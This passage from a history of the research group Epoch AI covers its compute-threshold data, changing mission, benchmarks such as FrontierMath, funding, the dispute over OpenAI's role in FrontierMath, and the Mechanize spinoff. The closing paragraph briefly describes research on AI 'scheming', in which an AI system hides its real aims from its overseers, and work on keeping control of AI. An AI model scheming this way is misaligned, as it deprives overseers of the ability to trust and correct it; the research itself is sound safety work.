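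Epoch's estimates can identify models that might be over a threshold, but they often can't establish whether a model is over it. For example, the low end of Sevilla's range for Gemini Ultra is exactly the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator needs the developer's own calculation, and the European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 describe two methods for making it, one based on hardware and the other on the model's architecture. These resemble the two methods in Epoch's 2022 guide, though OpenAI had already used both in 2018.

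The database has been most useful for showing how quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs become ten times bigger about every 17 months. On Epoch's list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and both came out after Trump revoked the US order, so the order may never have applied to a released model. The EU's lower threshold covered dozens of models by mid-2025. Epoch AI concluded that regulators will have to handle many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

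## How the mission broadened, 2023 to 2026

A regulator can use a count of the models above a compute threshold whether or not transformative AI is close. Epoch does far more work of this kind than it did in 2022, and its mission statement no longer mentions transformative AI. It now aims to help society understand AI without taking sides. Its tests of what models can do have become better known than its compute data, and AI companies have paid for some of them. In 2025 this funding led to a public dispute over OpenAI's role in a mathematics benchmark. Another dispute followed when several employees left for a startup that aims to automate all work.

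### The wording of the mission

The table compares the founding announcement with the mission statements of June 2025 and 2026.

| | June 2022 | June 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | "When and how" transformative AI will arrive | "The trajectory of AI" | "The drivers, progress, and impact" of AI |
| Task | Clarify the question, improve forecasts, support AI strategy | Improve society's understanding | Improve society's understanding, build a shared scientific foundation |
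| Users | Grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers | A broad audience, including policy experts, journalists and AI developers | Anyone working for good outcomes from AI, "from governments to entrepreneurs" |
| Stance | None stated | Neutral on whether advancing AI is good; no policy positions | "Neutral to any specific agenda" |

The most important change is the subject, from when transformative AI will arrive to "the trajectory of AI". Someone who doubts that transformative AI will arrive has little interest in the date. Asking about the trajectory doesn't require assuming anything about where AI is heading, so a skeptic can use the answer too.

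Epoch changed the wording of its mission in steps. In *Epoch Impact Report 2022*, it had already added the economic effects of advanced AI to its questions. It wanted to enable better governance, partly by studying which "levers" could influence AI progress. By June 2025, it took no position on whether anyone should use them.

Sevilla gave the reasons in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025). A few people who work closely with AI hold most of the information about it, while policymakers, journalists and other industries get a limited and delayed view. He argued that people would make better decisions on average if everyone knew more, although he expected to disagree with some of those decisions. Epoch's staff were also split on whether advancing AI would be good for society.

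This argument depends heavily on the words "on average." Figures on compute growth help both an official who wants to limit AI and an investor who wants to build a bigger data center, and Sevilla offered no evidence about which effect is larger. Some evidence suggests that neutrality wins readers. In a 2025 Epoch AI survey, Abigail Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI said that federal policy circles in Washington don't suspect Epoch of motivated reasoning. Epoch chose which replies to publish, but they came from people at AI safety groups, think tanks and Google DeepMind, who don't agree on much else.

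Epoch doesn't recommend policies, but it does point out their consequences, as it did with the EU's compute threshold. An official would probably take that as advice. The group was more direct in 2023, when it called on researchers to report their compute.

Epoch AI now describes neutrality as its founding purpose. This simplifies the history, because the 2022 announcement offered support for AI strategy and was written for people who already took transformative AI seriously. But the newer description fits the frustration with vague talk about AI that Sevilla described to Filan, so neutrality and support for AI strategy were probably both motives from the start.

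Much of the original program has survived under the new name. Epoch still collects data first, publishes most of its work and hopes to inform important decisions. In the same interview, Sevilla restated the "when and how" of 2022, saying that Epoch was constantly thinking about when AI would reach different levels of automation and how fast the transition would be. Forecasters still use the results. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, said in the 2025 survey that its updated analysis of AI timelines frequently used numbers from Epoch's reports.

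### Economic models and tests of ability

Compute data describe the inputs to AI, but since 2023 Epoch has put much more work into studying AI's outputs, starting with its effects on the economy. That year it published a review of the arguments that AI could cause explosive economic growth and the most plausible objections to them. Sevilla told Filan he was disappointed that mainstream economists had done so little on the subject, when they could already learn a lot about it from their existing growth models.

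Epoch tried to fill the gap with GATE, its 2025 economic model. Like Davidson's takeoff model, GATE has a loop in which automation raises output and higher output funds more investment in AI. In its results, the economy can reinvest more than a fifth of each year's output in AI, and growth can become explosive even when it is uncertain how many tasks AI can ever automate. GATE is more a way to explore assumptions than a forecast, since Epoch said it still needed calibration with real data before it could give realistic predictions.

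A model like this requires estimates of which tasks AI can do at a given level of compute, and the existing research was little help. David Owen of Epoch had reviewed studies of which tasks are easiest to automate and found that their results all conflicted. Sevilla told Filan that nobody had a good answer to what an AI model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP could do. Epoch had therefore started its own benchmarking program.

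OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a mostly private collection of very hard mathematics problems that became Epoch's best-known work. The core has 300 problems, and a later addition, Tier 4, has 50 at research level. Mathematicians wrote or improved most of the Tier 4 problems at a symposium, where experts tested and approved them. By January 2026, AI models had between them solved 17 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch keeps private.

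The main difficulty since then has been making benchmarks hard enough for new models. By September 2026, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026). Epoch responded with a benchmark of open problems, which no mathematician has solved but whose solutions a computer can check. Using unsolved problems also removes the risk that a developer has seen the answers.

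Epoch also tests new models on other people's benchmarks and publishes the results on a page that was its most visited in 2025. In October 2025 it added the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines at least four benchmark scores per model into a single number. An index was necessary because developers drop a benchmark once models nearly solve it and switch to harder ones on which older models were never tested.

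The index can place two models on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models have been tested on both. Those other models' scores show how much harder one benchmark is than the other. Epoch uses more than three dozen benchmarks. The method came from a joint project with Google DeepMind, which funded the work. The results suggested that AI capabilities began to improve faster around April 2024.

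In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, and Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch then gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, despite their near tie on the index.

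Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. The tasks and graders both came from Epoch, so the scores may not carry over to other workplaces. But they show that two models with the same index score can differ a good deal in usefulness.

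Epoch's research has also moved toward shorter formats. In 2025 it published 14 reports and papers, 30% fewer than the year before, but 38 short analyses built around a single chart and 40 issues of a newsletter, about ten times as many as in 2024. Almost a million people used its website. Short pieces suit a mission to inform the public better than one to build forecasting models, although they leave less room to explain how uncertain an estimate is.

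### Paying clients

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the organizations that have paid for its work since 2024.

| Type | Clients | Examples of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic | FrontierMath, evaluations of mathematical ability, a small pilot for a benchmark |
| Governments | EU AI Office, UK science and technology department, UK research agency ARIA | Consultations, data on chips |
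| Investors | Bridgewater, Sequoia Capital Global Equities | Consultations, trends in reinforcement learning |
| Others | Energy institute EPRI, evaluation group METR, Stanford's AI Index, Blitzy | Power demand of AI training, software benchmarks, training costs |

Epoch prefers clients who make important decisions about AI, questions it considers important anyway, and results it can publish. It makes exceptions on publication when, for example, a government asks about something sensitive. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid subsidizing its clients, and uses the profits for public research. Since the June 2025 statement, its criteria have also included full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

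That test matters for a report like *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned. Epoch extended the trends in compute, power and data to 2030 and concluded that the obstacles to further scaling could probably be overcome. This agrees with Epoch's earlier research, so there is no particular reason to think the client influenced it. Still, the conclusion suits a company that is spending heavily on scaling, and readers need to know who paid for the report to judge it properly.

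Epoch also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks. It reasons that these stocks would gain value in scenarios where its work matters most. The drawback is that Epoch, which is neutral about AI progress, does better financially when investors are optimistic about AI. Epoch discloses the investments and describes them as part of a diversified portfolio.

### Independence and funding

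Epoch left its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, and became an independent charity in early 2025, according to its report on that year. The legal preparations probably began earlier. A filing with the California Secretary of State, apparently from 2024 judging by its number, names Besiroglu as chief executive of a Delaware corporation called Epoch Artificial Intelligence, Inc. Sevilla ran the organization as director, and his Epoch AI staff page, *Jaime Sevilla*, now gives his title as chief executive officer.

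Epoch got its own board when it became independent. In January 2026 the members were Sevilla, Maria de la Lama, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra. Davidson and Cotra wrote the two Open Philanthropy forecasting models that had shaped Epoch's early research, so Epoch's original question has defenders on the board regardless of its mission statement.

Epoch remains financially dependent on the funder that started it. The table lists the grants from Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

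| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centers |
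| July 2026 | $600,000 | Compute budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

These grants total about $47.8 million. Almost half of that comes from the October 2026 grant, which is more than four times what Epoch spent in 2025. Open Philanthropy filed the April 2023 grant under potential risks from advanced AI, as it had the first one. It described the purpose as understanding the pace of AI progress and helping to forecast advanced AI and its economic effects.

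The other donations for which Epoch lists an amount come to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving has supplied roughly 96% of the total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $646,000 in 2026, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $600,000 in 2025. Likith Govindaiah gave $400,000, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 for a pilot benchmark. Sentinel Bio paid $165,000 for work on biological models, and Carl Shulman gave $100,000. Girish Sastry, who had advised the volunteers in 2021, gave $100,000 for research on robotics. Schmidt Sciences funded the pilot of the open-problems benchmark, but Epoch doesn't state the amount.

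Epoch doesn't publish what its clients pay either, but its totals allow a rough guess. It raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025. Listed donations for that year come to nearly $10 million, which leaves a few hundred thousand dollars from all other sources, including 13 commissioned projects and consultations. Paid work may have been a much larger share of income in 2024. Epoch's total rose 40% in 2025, which implies about $7.4 million for 2024, and listed donations cover only $4.2 million of that. Some of the difference may be small gifts, or donations from early 2025 that Epoch counted in 2024. Some may also be payment from OpenAI, since Epoch built most of FrontierMath for the company in 2024.

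### FrontierMath and OpenAI

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. On December 20 OpenAI presented o3, a reasoning model, and reported that it had scored 25.2% on the benchmark, compared with 2.0% for the best earlier model. Around the same time, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

A critical LessWrong post in January 2025 claimed that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems did not know of OpenAI's involvement even after the o3 announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most thought that only Epoch would use them. Within days, Fortune's *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025) covered the story as a scandal that OpenAI's critics had seized on.

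Besiroglu replied for Epoch that it had made a mistake. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the data until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI laboratory was paying, but it had not done so systematically and had not named the laboratory.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then stated that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had all the problems and the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was still finalizing as a holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models on the benchmark but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

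Epoch AI also wrote that the contract had never prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. This is less favorable to Epoch than Besiroglu's reply. Both accounts can be true if the contract only barred Epoch from naming OpenAI. Epoch could then have told every contributor that an AI company was involved, but it didn't. In June 2025 Sevilla said more plainly that the mistake was disclosing OpenAI's funding only to contributors who explicitly asked.

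One concern was whether the o3 score was real. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but the agreement was only verbal. Readers urged Epoch to get it in writing, although one contributor doubted this would help, since nobody outside OpenAI could check. A holdout set is a better safeguard, because a model that has memorized answers will do worse on problems whose answers its developer never had. But Epoch hadn't finished the set when OpenAI announced its score, and the set's 50 problems allow only a rough check. A model that can solve 25% of such problems would typically score between about 13% and 37% on a random 50, so the holdout could expose widespread memorization but not a modest advantage.

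Some critics worried more that the benchmark was helping OpenAI build better models. A developer that can run a hard test whenever it likes can try it on many small experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. The promise not to train on the problems did nothing to prevent this. Some mathematicians may have contributed because they believed they were helping the public watch for dangerous abilities, and might have refused if they had known the benchmark could be used this way.

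Others thought the harm was small, since OpenAI already had plenty of difficult problems, and that the public learned something valuable about how fast AI was improving. I don't think the size of the harm settles the matter, because contributors could reasonably want to weigh that trade-off themselves, and Epoch had made the choice for them.

Epoch then promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. Sevilla added in June 2025 that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them. He acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its FrontierMath results.

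The rules about ownership and access came too late for Tier 4, which OpenAI had also commissioned and only OpenAI could see. But Epoch held back a larger share of Tier 4's problems, 20 out of 50, compared with 50 out of 300 in the earlier tiers. OpenAI has remained a client, and in 2026 it paid for work on an audit of FrontierMath's data and on the program that checks solutions to the open problems. Epoch now lists these projects publicly, which it had not done with the original contract.

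### Mechanize

Three months after the FrontierMath dispute, Epoch faced criticism over a startup announced by current and former staff. On April 17, 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who had all worked on Epoch's forecasting models, introduced the company in *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* and said it would work toward "the full automation of the economy". Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that Barnett had already left Epoch and that the other two would stay for about another month. Sevilla later said that Besiroglu and three other employees had left for Mechanize.

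Mechanize planned to build simulated workplaces where AI models could practice whole jobs, including working on long tasks without clear criteria for success, coordinating with other people, and changing plans when something goes wrong. Models would learn in these environments by reinforcement learning, and AI developers could also use them as tests. Barnett and colleagues put the potential market at $60 trillion a year, roughly what all the world's workers earn. They wanted to realize the resulting abundance "as soon as possible". Their investors included Nat Friedman, who had also paid for a pilot of FrontierMath.

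People worried about AI risk reacted harshly. Holly Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Dyos also quotes an X user who took the news as near confirmation that Epoch's research had been directly helping to develop the most advanced models. Epoch had shared the announcement from its own account and wished the founders luck, which some critics read as an endorsement.

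The blogger thezvi collected more detailed objections in *You Better Mechanize*. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute respected the founders' work at Epoch, but saw the company as another entrant in the race to build general AI and expected automation to be a huge loss for most people. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the founders had no plan for "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence as AI takes over their roles in the economy. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, found it jarring that people who had built evaluations as a public good were now using that experience to speed up AI.

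Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, disagreed with others in the same circles. He welcomed a push toward specialized AI that does useful work because he considered general superintelligence much more dangerous. Ngo answered that he had hardly ever seen a less specialized product, since coordinating with others and handling long, vague tasks are about as general as skills get. Ngo's argument is stronger, at least judging by the company's own description of its plans.

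Tao Lin, who had talked with all three founders over several years, said he didn't feel betrayed. He said they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to faster progress. Besiroglu denied that they had belonged to the AI safety community. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed and pointed to Epoch's public statements, including one Sevilla made three months earlier, that he took AI risks seriously.

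Some critics also complained that donors who wanted to reduce risk might have paid for research by people who no longer shared that aim, since Epoch had raised funds in 2023 for work that would run until late 2025. The grant descriptions only partly support this complaint. Open Philanthropy made the grants as part of its work on AI risk, but it paid for research on trends and forecasts, which Epoch delivered.

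The disagreement depends heavily on timing, as thezvi pointed out. The founders of Mechanize didn't expect AI that could fully replace a remote worker until 2040 to 2045. If they are right, faster automation mostly brings ordinary benefits forward, but if superintelligence is close, it leaves less time to make AI safe. Epoch's models had not settled the matter even for the people who built them, as the founders' dates were more than a decade later than the median from Barnett and Besiroglu's own Direct Approach. In a November 2026 debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Erdil still gave 2040 as his median for full automation.

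The founders answered their critics at length in November 2025. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that they wanted to engage with the claim that their work would destroy the world, but that the AI safety community had no standard argument or single text to respond to. Their main complaint, as the title indicates, was that no evidence could count against the predictions.

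### Did Epoch's work speed AI up?

In 2024 Filan asked Sevilla whether Epoch's research would speed up AI development, a question Sevilla had also faced when Epoch was founded. This time Sevilla said it would, to an extent, because understanding AI better helps people build it better. But he thought companies already knew most of what Epoch published, and that a better-informed public was a benefit to weigh against any speedup. He was unsure how fast AI should advance. Some days he thought more time would be better for society, and other days he thought going faster was worth it.

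His claim that companies already knew is weaker than it would have been in 2022. In the same interview he agreed that Epoch might be better than AI companies at seeing trends, because they focus on details while Epoch looks at the broader picture. Epoch's later work has also been directly useful to them. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said in the 2025 survey that the company uses the method behind the capabilities index to understand its internal models. He was also exploring it as a way to forecast dangerous capabilities, so it may help with safety as well as development.

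It is hard to estimate how much Epoch's work has accelerated AI. The leading companies spend billions of dollars a year on research, while Epoch spent $5 million in 2025. Its benchmarks are the most likely to have had an effect, because researchers can optimize against a good test, and good tests are scarce.

After the Mechanize announcement, Sevilla said that he had co-founded Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and that he had become more skeptical of the risks as he learned more. On balance, he supported faster AI development. He worried about concentration of power and gradual disempowerment, but not much about a violent AI takeover, and put the chance that AI would turn out badly for humanity at 15%. He stressed that these were his own views and that his colleagues' views varied.

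In its official answer, a June 2025 statement, Epoch said it would work on projects that sped AI up or slowed it down, as long as their main purpose was public understanding. Sevilla wrote that Epoch was not a company incubator, but that it was natural for people with different beliefs to work there for a time and then leave. If former employees wanted to make money from work they had done at Epoch, it might negotiate a fair price. One reader challenged Sevilla's main argument, that better information leads to better decisions, by asking why some of the best-informed people in the field had just made such a bad one. The reader assumed that founding Mechanize was a bad decision, which the two sides dispute, but the objection does show that people can share all of Epoch's data and still draw opposite conclusions.

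Sevilla's other example was Marius Hobbhahn, the co-founder who had measured utilization rates for the compute estimates. He left to create Apollo Research, an AI safety organization that studies "scheming", in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. Apollo also works on evaluations, AI governance, and ways of keeping control of AI systems. According to Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, Epoch's former sponsor supported both Epoch and Apollo in 2023. Besiroglu, who had helped found Epoch with Hobbhahn and worked on the same datasets, now builds training environments to automate work sooner, while Hobbhahn looks for signs that AI systems are deceiving their developers.
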